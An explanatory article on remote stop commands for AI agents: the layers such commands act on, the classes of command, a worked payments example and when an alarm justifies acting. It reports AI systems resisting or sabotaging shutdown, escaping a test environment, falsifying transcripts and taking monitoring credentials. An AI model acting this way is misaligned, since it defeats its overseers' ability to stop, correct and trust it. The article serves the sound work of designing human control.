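# Remote Kill Commands for AI Systems: Kinds of Command, Their Effects and Their Security

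## What a remote stop command is and what it has to reach

A remote kill command is an instruction that a person, an organisation or a program outside an AI system sends to slow, pause or otherwise limit the system, extract evidence from it, force it to stop, or make it permanently unusable. The name comes from the kill switch on industrial machinery, although not all of these commands switch the system off. "Remote" means that control comes from outside the system. The sender may be in the next room, as long as the instruction travels over a channel, usually a computer network, to a component that the AI system does not control.

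Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which are programs that pass a task to a language model, read its output and carry out the actions specified in the output, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice. Public interest in stopping agents grew after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that there is no single plug to pull, because a powerful system runs across many computers. The Indian Express (2026) added that data centres have backup systems to preserve work during an outage, which makes that work harder to stop.

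### Shutdowns, buttons and requests

In an orderly shutdown, the program stops itself after finishing or handing over its current work and saving its records. Where there is time, this is usually the better way to stop, and sometimes the only safe one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control and an abrupt halt can release them. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 separates a category 0 stop, which removes power at once, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A remote command can order either kind. But an orderly shutdown relies on the program still behaving properly, and an operator who needs a kill command often has reason to doubt that.

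A local emergency button sits on or beside the machine. Under the standard ISO 13850, a single human action must set it off, and it must override all other functions. Anyone present can press it without an identity check. Engineers usually wire the button so that current flows through it while the machine runs, so a cut wire also stops the machine. With a network command, by contrast, the receiver has to establish who sent it. If the channel breaks, the system keeps running unless it has a dead man's switch, a mechanism that stops it when permission to run no longer arrives.

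Typing "stop" into an agent's conversation only gives the model more text to process. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, where the developer's standing text ranks above anything the user types, made most models more likely to resist. The tests were artificial, and Perez says they show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. A benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios put the rate of shutdown resistance at about 16%, which is still far too high for an emergency control. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match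 the owner's.

Perez's solution is to separate the model from the program around it. To send an email, a model only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Output in which a model resists shutdown likewise has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, and an operator can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. A remote kill command goes to this software, so it does not need the model's agreement.

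### The example system

The worked numbers come from an invented firm, whose traffic is more regular than a real firm's would be. The firm runs 200 AI agents that pay invoices through a bank. Each agent makes three payments a minute, so together they make 600 a minute, or ten a second. To make a payment, an agent presents a credential, a digital key issued by the firm's credential service and valid for five minutes. The language model behind the agents runs on the firm's own accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic. Suppose the agents begin to pay invoices twice and somebody decides to stop them.

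### From issuer to acknowledgement

Cyber defence already has a standard language for commands like this one. OpenC2 (Open Command and Control), published by the standards body OASIS, is used to instruct firewalls and similar equipment. Its version 2.0 was still a draft in May 2024. A "producer" sends a command to a "consumer", which carries it out and can return a response. The command must contain an action and a target. It may also contain arguments, such as a start time or duration, and a profile that identifies the function meant to perform the action. For the example firm, the action would be "stop" and the target would be the 200 payment agents. The profile would identify the process manager, the software that starts and ends programs.

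OpenC2's producer corresponds to the issuer here. Its consumer both checks a command and carries it out. Here those jobs are separate, with the receiver checking the command and the actuator carrying it out, because a component can check a command correctly and still fail to execute it.

**Issuer.** OpenC2 assumes that someone has detected the problem and decided, on good grounds, to act. In practice, a lot goes wrong before anyone sends a command. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Perez uses the case to show that having a control does not mean people will decide to use it. Organisations add further delays. Under OpenAI's new procedure, according to Axios, responders to a serious alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm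 is false. If the example firm adopted this rule, which is strict by most standards, and used the full half hour, its agents would make 18,000 payments before anyone sent a command.

**Channel.** The network may lose the command or deliver it late, and another 100 payments go out for every ten seconds of delay. An attacker may block or delay the command (suppression), alter it, or record a genuine one and resend it later (replay). OpenC2 leaves protection against all of this to other standards.

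**Receiver.** The receiver has to decide whether the command is genuine, whether this issuer may give it and whether it is fresh. Lax checks let an outsider shut down the payments business, while strict ones may reject a genuine command because a key has expired. An OpenC2 consumer also ignores a command whose profile it does not support, so a software update that changes the supported profile could disable the stop without anyone noticing until they needed it.

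**Actuator.** The process manager may lack permission to end some of the programs, or its list of programs may be out of date. If the list contains only 180 of the 200 agents, the other 20 keep making 60 payments a minute.

**Acknowledgement.** A reply of "done" can mean that the receiver accepted the command, that the actuator tried to carry it out, that the processes have ended, or that no further payment can happen. The issuer wants the last of these, called quiescence, in which neither the stopped system nor anything it started can still cause an effect. The reply usually establishes much less. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that cancellation in MCP and A2A, two protocols through which agents use tools and give each other work, is cooperative and does not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped.

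No reply at all is worse, since either the command or the answer may have been lost. Resending a stop command does little harm if the receiver is built to expect repeats, but resending a payment can duplicate it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a purchase that times out but may already have gone through, in which case a retry buys a second item. An issuer who restarts the payment agents without finding out what happened to the unanswered payments could cause the same fault that led to the stop.

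### The layers a command can act on

The system that the command has to stop has several parts, often on different machines. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. The table rearranges these by what a command can act on, and adds sub-agents, credentials and stored weights.

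| Layer | What it is | What a command can do there | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Ordinary software that calls the model and carries out its requests | End the process | Work already handed to others; a copy started elsewhere |
| Sub-agents | Further agents that do parts of the task | End each one | Any sub-agent missing from the records |
| Credentials | Passwords and digital keys to accounts and services | Revoke them or refuse to renew them | Requests that a service has already accepted |
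| Network access | Connections to tools, other services and the internet | Block them at a switch or firewall | Local computation; any route the block misses |
| Model service | The servers that run the model and answer the program's calls | Stop answering | The program, with its earlier instructions |
| Accelerators | The chips that do the model's arithmetic | Withdraw access or cut the power | Programs and services on other machines |
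| Stored weights | Files of the numbers that the model learned in training | Lock or delete the files | A server that has already loaded them; other copies |

These layers depend on one another only at certain moments. An agent program needs the model to choose its next step, but not to complete a payment that the model has already requested. If the example firm stops only the model service, 200 programs will still have valid credentials and unfinished instructions. Some programs would also switch to a different model if their usual one stopped responding.

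If the firm ends the 200 programs instead, payments that the bank has already received still go through. If each takes two seconds to process, about 20 are in progress at any moment, and neither the process manager nor revoking the agents' credentials can stop them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that revocation blocks a retry, but only coordination with the service executing a request can prevent its effect.

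Revocation is also weaker if the bank checks each credential without asking the firm's credential service whether it is still valid. The bank will then accept a revoked credential until it expires. If the programs are still running, they can make up to five minutes of payments, or 3,000, after the revocation. If the expiry times are evenly spread, the expected number is about 1,500.

Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, works at the credential layer. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved, Axios reports. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but even if that is true, the claim covers only what the agent can do next, not what it has already submitted. Revoking a session also doesn't remove the agent's identity. According to *Identity Management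 for Agentic AI* (2025), a compromised agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after revocation, and only de-provisioning, which permanently removes the identity, ends them.

Blocking the network is useful because a network policy can keep an agent off the public internet without anyone knowing how it plans to do its task, as Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation*. But the block has to cover every route, because if the agent loses access to one tool, its program may retry, use a substitute or send the task through another channel. A careless block can also cut the path that carries the firm's own commands and acknowledgements, which is a good reason to give them a separate path.

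Delegation makes all of this harder. An agent may have passed work to other agents, scheduled a job for tonight or launched a program that runs independently, and Lu observes that ending the agent leaves these in place. Ending it can also start a new task, if a program is configured to run one when the agent's regular signal stops. The operator must disable that task before stopping the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for agents, repeats an observation from the legal literature that stopping an agent may require separate action on each sub-agent. It proposes revoking the parent's authority in a way that also invalidates every credential derived from it. This works only where the revocation reaches. In the design in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the software running the agents must report any sub-agent it cannot reach, and call in human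 staff if the revocation takes longer than its declared limit.

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which every local sign indicates that the work has stopped when it has not. The controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token that started the work and detects that the local process has exited. But a queue elsewhere had already accepted a message from that process, and a remote worker then acts on it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none had pause, cancel and timeout controls that reliably prevented further effects.

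### Copies that other people hold

A provider that runs a model on servers under its control can stop that service completely. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages until 1 July. Perez treats the episode mainly as a dispute over who may order a stop. The episode also shows that Anthropic could carry out a stop, but only by also cutting off users the order did not cover.

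The same provider has no such power over copies of the weights that others hold. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them on their own chips without connecting to the developer, so a command to the developer's servers changes nothing on those machines. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 reflected this limit by defining a full shutdown to cover only the copies and derivatives that the developer controls. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch is close to impossible, and advises firms to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's.

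The example firm holds the weights and owns the accelerators, so it can send a command to every layer in the table without asking anyone. If another company developed the model, that company can't reach any of those layers. Neither company can reach the bank's queue, so the firm has to ask the bank to stop a payment there.

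## The four kinds of command and what each does

If the example firm suspects that its agents are paying invoices twice, it can slow them down, collect their logs, end their processes or delete the model they rely on. All four commands travel the same route from issuer to actuator, but their effects differ greatly. The firm can return a throttled agent to full speed within seconds, but it cannot recover a model once its last copy is deleted. It therefore makes sense to sort commands by their effect.

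An operating command changes how a system runs, and a later command can reverse the change. A risk-analysis command makes the system or its host produce evidence, such as a status report, a log or a snapshot (a copy of the system's state at one moment). A forced stop ends the system's activity without its cooperation, and the system can be recovered afterward. A destruction command is meant to make a model, its data or its hardware permanently unusable.

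| | Operating | Risk-analysis | Forced stop | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit or change the work while keeping the system available | Find out what the system has done and what state it is in | End activity at once | Prevent anyone from using the model, data or hardware again |
| Layer it acts on | Agent program, credentials, network access, model service | Any layer that keeps records, above all the host | Any layer from the agent program down to the accelerators | Stored weights, the keys that unlock them, accelerators |
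| Can it be undone? | Yes, except for work done or missed in the meantime | It usually changes nothing, but nobody can recall leaked data | Yes, by restarting, minus any unsaved work | No |
| Does it need the target's cooperation? | For a tidy pause, yes; for a throttle outside the agent, no | For a status report, yes; for a log or snapshot that the host takes, no | No | No |
| Cost if sent wrongly | Slower or poorer service, unfinished tasks | Exposed data, staff time, sometimes a slower system | An outage, lost work, lost evidence in memory | Permanent loss of the asset and of any evidence in it |
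| Proof that it worked | The new rate, permissions or version, measured outside the agent | Complete and recent evidence that the target could not have edited | Quiescence, observed from outside | No usable copy remains, which is very hard to establish |

The row on cooperation matters most to an operator who no longer trusts the agents. A request to pause at a convenient moment works only if the agent program notices it and complies. The firm can throttle the same agent without its help at a gateway, a server that every payment passes through on its way to the bank. The operator also needs proof that the command worked from a source the agent can't write to. For a throttle, the bank's count of incoming payments is better evidence than the agent program's report that it has slowed down.

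A mistaken forced stop causes more harm than downtime alone. MITRE's *System Shutdown/Reboot*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, treats shutting down a machine as an attack in its own right because it cuts off legitimate users and hinders incident response. If the example firm wrongly stops all its agents for an hour, 36,000 payments don't go out. The firm can send most of them later, but it loses whatever the agents held only in memory, including anything that would have explained the original alarm.

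The four kinds are a working division, not an agreed standard. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is the closest to an international standard on the subject. Its abstract covers observing a system's state, moving the system to another state and transferring control, but does not name classes of command. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is preparing a recommendation, *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, with a target date of March 2027.

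*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for kill switches, instead sorts commands by how they reach the agent. An internal switch changes the agent itself, for example its weights or system prompt, and needs privileged access to the model. An external switch acts only through what the agent reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool, so a website owner could use one against a stranger's agent. This distinction is helpful for someone defending a website, but it leaves out whether the agent can be started again afterwards, which matters most to an operator. Under the four-part division, text on a web page that persuades an agent to halt isn't a forced stop, because it works only if the model responds to it.

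### Throttle and restrict

A throttle limits how much a system does in a given time. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, describes limits on how often people may use a model, which a developer can set for each user, per hour or per day. An operator can limit an agent's actions in the same way. Suppose the example firm cuts each agent from three payments a minute to three every ten minutes. The 200 agents then make 60 payments a minute, so 1,800 payments go through during a half-hour investigation instead of 18,000. If one payment in a hundred is a duplicate, 18 duplicates go through instead of 180.

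The invoices keep arriving, however, and after half an hour 16,200 are waiting. The agents can clear this backlog only if they can work faster than they did before. If each can make four payments a minute, or 800 in all, the backlog shrinks by 200 a minute and takes 81 minutes to clear.

A throttle can also limit the wrong thing. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, mentions throttling a model's inference rate (the speed at which it produces answers), users' access to it, or its share of computing power. Slowing the model may barely slow the payments, because a single answer can request fifty of them. A limit on each agent fails if the agents can start more agents. The firm can cap payments reliably only by counting them at the gateway, which all of them pass through.

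To reverse a throttle cleanly, the actuator must have saved the previous limit, the running count and the queue of waiting work. If it keeps the count only in memory, a restart resets the count to zero and gives the agents a fresh allowance. A command in OASIS's OpenC2 language can specify a stop time or a duration for the throttle, which suits planned maintenance. During an investigation, a throttle that ends automatically may lift before anyone has found the fault, so the safer default is to keep it in place until an authorised person removes it.

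A restriction removes a particular ability. It may apply to certain users, to one of the system's capabilities or to a type of use, and *Deployment Corrections* treats these as separate measures that a developer can combine. The example firm could let its agents keep reading invoices and preparing payments but withdraw their right to submit them. Staff could then inspect what the agents would have paid, without any money leaving the account. Or the firm could let the agents keep submitting payments and have the gateway reject any invoice number it has already received, which would block the suspected fault and little else.

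Narrower commands are easier to send early. *Deployment Corrections* points out that customers and shareholders object when a developer withdraws a model they depend on. A developer who can restrict one capability has less reason to hesitate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need thresholds for such steps, as well as continuous logging and monitoring. Without these, developers can use the milder commands to put off a necessary stop.

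Before restricting an agent's permissions, the firm should save an exact list of them, because administrators who have to reconstruct permissions in a hurry tend to grant too many. The restriction must also apply to credentials that the agents already hold, since the bank may keep accepting these, with their broader permissions, until they expire.

### Pause and resume

A pause holds the system where it is, with its work intact, until a resume command arrives. Freezing a program is easy, since the host can stop giving it processor time, but interrupting whatever the program was doing can cause problems.

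If the process manager freezes all 200 agents at once, the bank still completes the 20 or so payments in progress, but the frozen agents don't record them. If the agents retry those payments when they resume, the pause will have caused about 20 more duplicate payments, which are the fault under investigation.

The firm can avoid this by letting each agent finish its current payment and pausing it before the next one. This takes about two seconds, and only the 20 payments already in progress go through. It requires the agents' cooperation, so the command should include a deadline, perhaps five seconds, after which the process manager freezes any agent still running. The firm then has to treat the outcome of each frozen agent's last payment as unknown.

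For each agent, the saved state should include the step it had reached, the records it had locked, its instructions and limits, and every request it had sent, with each request's unique reference number and any answer received. The agent program must record each request before sending it. If it sends a payment request first, a freeze between the two steps leaves a payment in the bank's records but not in the firm's. The firm can use the reference numbers to ask the bank what happened to each unanswered payment request before any agent tries again.

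Even an orderly pause causes problems if it lasts. Other programs may be waiting for records that the paused agents have locked. The agents' credentials expire after five minutes, so after a longer pause all 200 need new ones at the same time. A process manager that treats unresponsive agents as crashed may start replacements, in which case a resume command leaves 400 agents running. A supplier may cancel an invoice or report that its bank details were stolen during the pause, and a resumed agent then carries on with a decision it made an hour earlier. Some tasks should not stop halfway. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, a pause may leave both incomplete, so it is better to finish the move or undo it first.

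A pause can also cover individual actions rather than the whole system. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring can stall a risky action and alert staff. If a firm held back only suspicious payments, a few invoices would wait and the rest of the work would continue. This depends on the monitoring detecting which payments are suspicious.

Resume deserves stricter checks than the other operating commands because it lets the system act again. Sending it by mistake can restart the harm, which is more serious than the delay to invoices caused by a mistaken pause. Before sending a resume command, the example firm should settle the unanswered payments, discard outdated decisions and confirm that only one copy of each agent will start.

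It should also restore the agents' limits along with their tasks. The security vendor miniOrange describes an agent that, instead of pausing, went back to the last goal still in its memory, which was to delete emails, and kept running despite typed orders to stop until someone ended its process. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the details, but operators can easily guard against this kind of failure by keeping the limits in the gateway or the credential service, where they apply regardless of what is in the model's memory.

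The firm can then resume in stages. If it first releases ten of its 200 agents, they will make 30 payments a minute, or 300 in ten minutes. If each payment still has an independent 1% chance of being duplicated, the chance of seeing at least one duplicate among the 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Releasing all 200 agents at once would give the same chance in 30 seconds, but they would make 6,000 payments in the ten minutes a person spent checking.

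### Fall back and roll back

A fallback passes the work to a simpler system, often one without AI. The example firm might keep a conventional program that pays an invoice only when it exactly matches a purchase order. If 40% of invoices match, the program pays 240 a minute and leaves 360 a minute to the staff. After an hour, 21,600 invoices are waiting for a person, so the firm can rely on this fallback for a few hours at most.

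The fallback needs an up-to-date record of what the agents have already paid, or it will pay some invoices again. It also needs its own credentials, because if it shares the agents' credentials, revoking them will disable the fallback too.

Mobile networks face the same problem on a much shorter timescale. Engineers are adding AI models to phones and base stations, but the industry has not settled how quickly a failing model must be replaced in 6G, the next generation of networks. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026) proposes that every phone and base station keep a non-AI fallback that it can switch to on its own after a timeout. A device may need the fallback because it has lost contact with the equipment that would have sent the command. The proposal comes from one independent researcher and is not part of any 6G standard.

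A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. Kumar uses the word for a return to either a previously validated model or the non-AI fallback, but it helps to distinguish them because an earlier model may have the same fault. For an agent, the earlier version includes the old weights, system prompt, program and tool settings. If a firm saved only the weights, a rollback would leave it running a combination that nobody had tested.

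A rollback doesn't undo anything the newer version did. Suppose the firm's latest update moved the list of paid invoices to a new database. The old version doesn't read that database, so after a rollback it treats every invoice paid since the update as unpaid. The firm must copy the list back before the old agents start. It should also check whether the update fixed a security flaw, because the rollback would bring the flaw back.

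Rollback is also harder when models work in pairs. In one planned mobile system, the phone uses a model to compress a report on radio conditions and the network uses a matching model to expand it. If only one side rolls back, the network's model receives data compressed by a model it wasn't meant to work with. Kumar suggests giving both sides an identifier for the intended pair and a time to switch, having each acknowledge the change, and moving both to a known recovery state if either doesn't respond. Faster delivery shortens the mismatch but doesn't help if one of the two commands is lost.

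Kumar also measured how much a correction loses by arriving late. In a simple simulation of one radio cell, conditions changed at the moment a new controller took over from a trusted one. Kumar ran 150 new controllers of widely varying quality, 20 times each, and added up how far the service fell short of its target:

| Method | No added delay | Five steps' delay | Forty steps' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
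| Switch to the new controller, with no correction | 47.02 | 47.02 | 47.02 |
| Blend old and new, reducing the new one's share at signs of instability | 7.57 | 34.97 | 44.38 |

Rollback to the old controller, triggered when performance crossed a threshold, cut the shortfall to 20.53 if the command took effect immediately. With five steps' delay the shortfall was 46.29, so about 97% of the benefit was lost. Blending kept more of its benefit after the same delay, but still less than a third. The steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, and Kumar says explicitly that the results can't set a deadline for a real network. They can't set one for a payments firm either. But an operator can use the same method, delaying its own corrective commands in a test to find out when they stop being worth sending.

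Preparation can shorten the delay. When a phone may soon need to change cells, current networks can send it the full settings for several candidate cells in advance, so the final command only has to identify one of them. Kumar suggests the same arrangement for models. The example firm could keep the previous version of its agents installed and ready to run, so that a rollback command contains little more than a version number.

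### Published command sets compared

The division can be tested against three sets of commands that others have drawn up for quite different machines: Kumar's for network equipment, the US bill's for large AI developers, and Musandu's for autonomous weapons. In *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), Musandu, an independent researcher, proposed a safety switch for weapons that select their own targets. The weapon turns its sensor data into a "codified key", a record of the target, the time and the weapon's condition. That key triggers one of 14 switching rules, which permit an attack, prevent it or disable the weapon.

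| Kind | Kumar | Musandu (rule numbers) | *AI Kill Switch Act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Switch model, roll back, fall back | Withhold an attack (3, 8), observe a ceasefire (11), override (14) | Throttle, restrict a capability, suspend, move to a backup or earlier version |
| Risk-analysis | None, although one command changes what the network monitors | None | None in the list of actions |
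| Forced stop | None | Disarm (5), abort (10, 12) | Stop inference, end user access, shut down |
| Destruction | None | Self-destruct (6, 7) | None |
| Outside the division | Activate a new model | Permit or invite an attack (1, 2, 4, 9), ignore a new key (13) | None |

Kumar's corrective commands all fit in the first row, as one would expect for a network that has to stay in service. The bill covers operating commands and forced stops. It has no destruction command, and after an emergency order the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the data the system reports about its own operation). The duty to keep telemetry serves part of the purpose of a risk-analysis command, but it only preserves evidence and doesn't make the system produce any.

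Musandu's rules fit the table less well. Their effects match, but few of them are remote commands, because the weapon's own sensors trigger them. For example, a missile calls off its attack when its sensors show that the "man planting a road-side bomb" is a toddler playing marbles. Only the ceasefire rule involves a command centre, and even that rule may be triggered by the weapon's clock when a ceasefire timetable begins. If the sensors are wrong, the weapon misapplies the safety rule, and nobody outside can correct it.

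The 14 rules also contain a conflict that any designer of a command set should look for. When a weapon can no longer move, rule 5 disarms it and rule 6 destroys it. Musandu's design treats two rules triggered at once as a "key clash", in which the weapon cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for a new key. But the next key will report the same breakdown and trigger the same two rules. If the rules are read literally, a weapon with both installed would neither disarm nor destroy itself. A sensible fix is to give priority to the more reversible command. A receiver that gets a stop and a destruction command together should carry out the stop and ask about the destruction command, since the operator can still destroy a stopped system later.

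### Commands that fit two classes

The class of some of these commands depends on how someone carries them out. The bill includes "suspending" a system without saying how, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, uses the same word. Suspension is an operating command if the agent finishes its current step and waits, but if the host freezes the agent without its cooperation, it works as a forced stop and the operator needs the proof that goes with one. A throttle set to zero or a restriction that removes every tool is also effectively a stop.

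A command language can hide such differences. OpenC2 lets the issuer omit the profile, and a receiver that supports several profiles then carries out the command in each one that accepts it. An order to stop an agent could therefore both end its process and block its network connection when the issuer wanted only one of these.

A request for evidence can bring all the risks of a pause, because the host may first have to pause the agent to take a consistent snapshot. If an agent keeps its memory only in its running process, a forced stop permanently erases that memory, even though the program can start again a second later.

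Revoking a key causes the most confusion because the term covers very different effects. If the example firm revokes its agents' payment credentials, it can issue 200 new ones the same afternoon, so this is a forced stop. If it destroys the credential service's signing key, which makes those credentials valid, the agents stay idle until the bank agrees to accept a new one. That might take days, but the firm can still recover. If the firm has encrypted its stored weights and erases the only decryption key, the files remain on the disk but nobody can use them again, so this is destruction unless another copy exists.

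A command's class therefore depends on what somebody can restore, and people are often wrong about that. A backup key may have been lost years ago, or the employee who knew how to reissue it may have left. Until the firm has completed a test recovery, it should treat revoking an important key as a destruction command.

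## Commands that gather evidence, and the choice of response

The example firm suspects duplicate payments but doesn't yet know whether the fault affects one agent or all 200, or whether the bank is processing single requests twice. To investigate, it can use a risk-analysis command to request a status report, an action log, a list of sub-agents and credentials, or a memory snapshot.

A status report gives an agent's version, current task and rate of work. It arrives in about a second and barely interrupts the agent, so the firm can request one even on a slight suspicion. An action log lists what the agent did, with times and reference numbers. The gateway's log is the most useful here, since the firm could sort it by invoice number to find which agents sent duplicates.

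The operator can see from the list of sub-agents and credentials how much there is to stop. One component's list may be incomplete, so the firm should get lists from two components and compare them. If the process manager lists only 180 of the 200 agents, the other 20 will appear in the credential service's record of renewals. Both lists must describe the same moment, since agents may start or finish between one list and the other.

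A memory snapshot copies everything a program holds in memory, including its instructions, its recent exchanges with the model and any request it has not yet recorded elsewhere. Because the copy also contains live credentials and suppliers' bank details, the firm should encrypt it, limit who can open it and replace the credentials afterwards.

### Evidence from outside the agent

An operator can also ask the model what it has been doing. The answer may provide leads, but the model produces it like any other text, and it can be wrong even without any intent to deceive.

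Agents may also tamper with the record of their actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts from the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that in at least 96 of them, or about 7%, the agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR saw only small tests of this technique, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. It warns that more extensive falsification would have been harder to detect.

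OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered output in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two organisations may be referring to different logs. Either way, an operator should not rely on a record that passes through software the agent can change.

The example firm can use the gateway's log, the bank's records and the host's list of running programs instead. Evidence from the host is reliable only while the agent is confined to its own environment. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained control of a machine beneath theirs and obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. After a breach like that, an operator has to check the host's records against those of another machine, because the agents may have falsified the monitoring data too.

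### A snapshot before the stop

Ending a process erases its memory, so the firm should take the snapshot first if it has time. Each host can freeze its agents, copy their memory and then end them. Suppose the 200 agents run on ten hosts, each agent uses 4 gigabytes of memory and each host can copy one gigabyte a second. The copying takes 80 seconds, during which the agents would make another 800 payments if they kept running. If the hosts freeze them first, only the 20 or so payments already in progress go through.

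Sometimes the firm can't wait 80 seconds. Freezing an agent doesn't freeze a sub-agent on another machine, and an agent that controls the host may be able to undo the freeze. In these cases, blocking the network at a separate switch is the better first step, because it limits what the agents can do and leaves their memory intact. If the firm has to end the processes immediately, it can still copy the memory of five agents and end the other 195.

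Stored files can be just as valuable. The agents in the July incident had kept material in an account on an outside storage service, and OpenAI preserved the files before removing them. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same attack. They might have taken longer to make that connection if OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them.

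### How a stop command goes wrong

Evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it correctly and in time. Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out in advance how that might fail. They list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For every command on the map, they work out when it would be unsafe and what could cause that.

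In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that STPA suits AI because a system can become dangerous even when every part behaves as intended. A stop command can fail in this way if it passes every check and ends the right process, but arrives too late to prevent the harm.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a generic AI company that uses agents to write code. In the paper's model, both the engineer using an agent and the company's safety staff can send a "Kill Instance" command.

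| How the command goes wrong | Example from Carlucci and colleagues | At the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent when needed | Safety staff leave an agent running while it produces dangerous output | Two duty officers each assume that the other has stopped the agents |
| Sent when not needed | An engineer ends an agent that is working normally | Two genuine invoices look like a duplicate, and the firm halts all payments |
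| Sent too early | An engineer ends an agent before it is clear that it has stopped responding | The firm ends the processes before copying their memory |
| Sent too late | Safety staff end an agent after it has produced harmful output | The bank has already paid the duplicates |
| Ended too soon or held too long | None | The agents resume with the fault still present, or stay paused for days after the repair |

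Carlucci and colleagues give no example for the last row, probably because ending a process has no duration. A pause or a network block lasts for some time, and OpenAI's response in early July, described below, included a stop that ended too soon.

To look for causes, the researchers had a language model generate about 250 sequences of events, which they grouped into about 30 types. Few involve broken equipment. Staff who have seen many harmless alarms stop reacting to them, and someone who knows that an agent should be stopped may hesitate because of the personal consequences of an outage. A command may go to the wrong agent, or the right agent may have moved to another machine. After a serious failure, staff may overcorrect and stop agents that are working normally. The researchers had no data on how often any of this happens, so the list is a set of possibilities for an operator to check.

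### When an alarm justifies a command

STPA doesn't show how to weigh a needless stop against a missed fault. For that, the firm can compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm if the firm ignores a real fault, and *C* the cost of acting against a sound system. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*, which rearranges to:

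*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a monitor checks the agents regularly, and a fault is present in one check out of 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm for 90% of faults and for 1% of checks with no fault. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, which set off 90 alarms. The other 99,900 checks set off 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, therefore indicate a fault.

If ignoring a real fault costs $2 million and a needless pause costs $50,000, the threshold for pausing is 50,000 / 2,050,000, or about 2.4%. The firm should therefore pause after an alarm, since the probability of a real fault is then about one in twelve, or 8%. Eleven needless pauses cost $550,000, well below the $2 million that the twelfth saves. If wrongly destroying the model costs $5 million, the threshold for destroying it is 5 / 7, or about 71%, far above the probability of a fault after one alarm.

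While the agents are paused, the firm can gather more evidence. Suppose it compares the gateway's log with the bank's records, and this check finds duplicates in 95% of real faults and 2% of false alarms. If it finds duplicates, the probability of a real fault rises from 8% to about 81%. If it finds none, the probability falls to about 0.5%, which is below the threshold for a pause, so the agents can go back to work.

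At 81%, the rule appears to permit destroying the model because it leaves out the cost of acting against a system that is faulty. This omission hardly matters for a pause, where counting the cost in both cases raises the threshold only from 2.4% to 2.5%. But destruction costs the firm its model whether or not the system is faulty. If the model would still be worth $5 million after a repair, the firm would be giving up $5 million to prevent $2 million of harm, which is not worthwhile at any probability. And if a pause has already stopped the duplicate payments, destruction prevents little further harm.

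The result also depends on how common faults are, which is often a guess. If a fault is present in only one check in 10,000, fewer than 1% of alarms are real and pausing is no longer worthwhile. With this monitor, pausing is worthwhile only if faults are present in more than about one check in 3,600.

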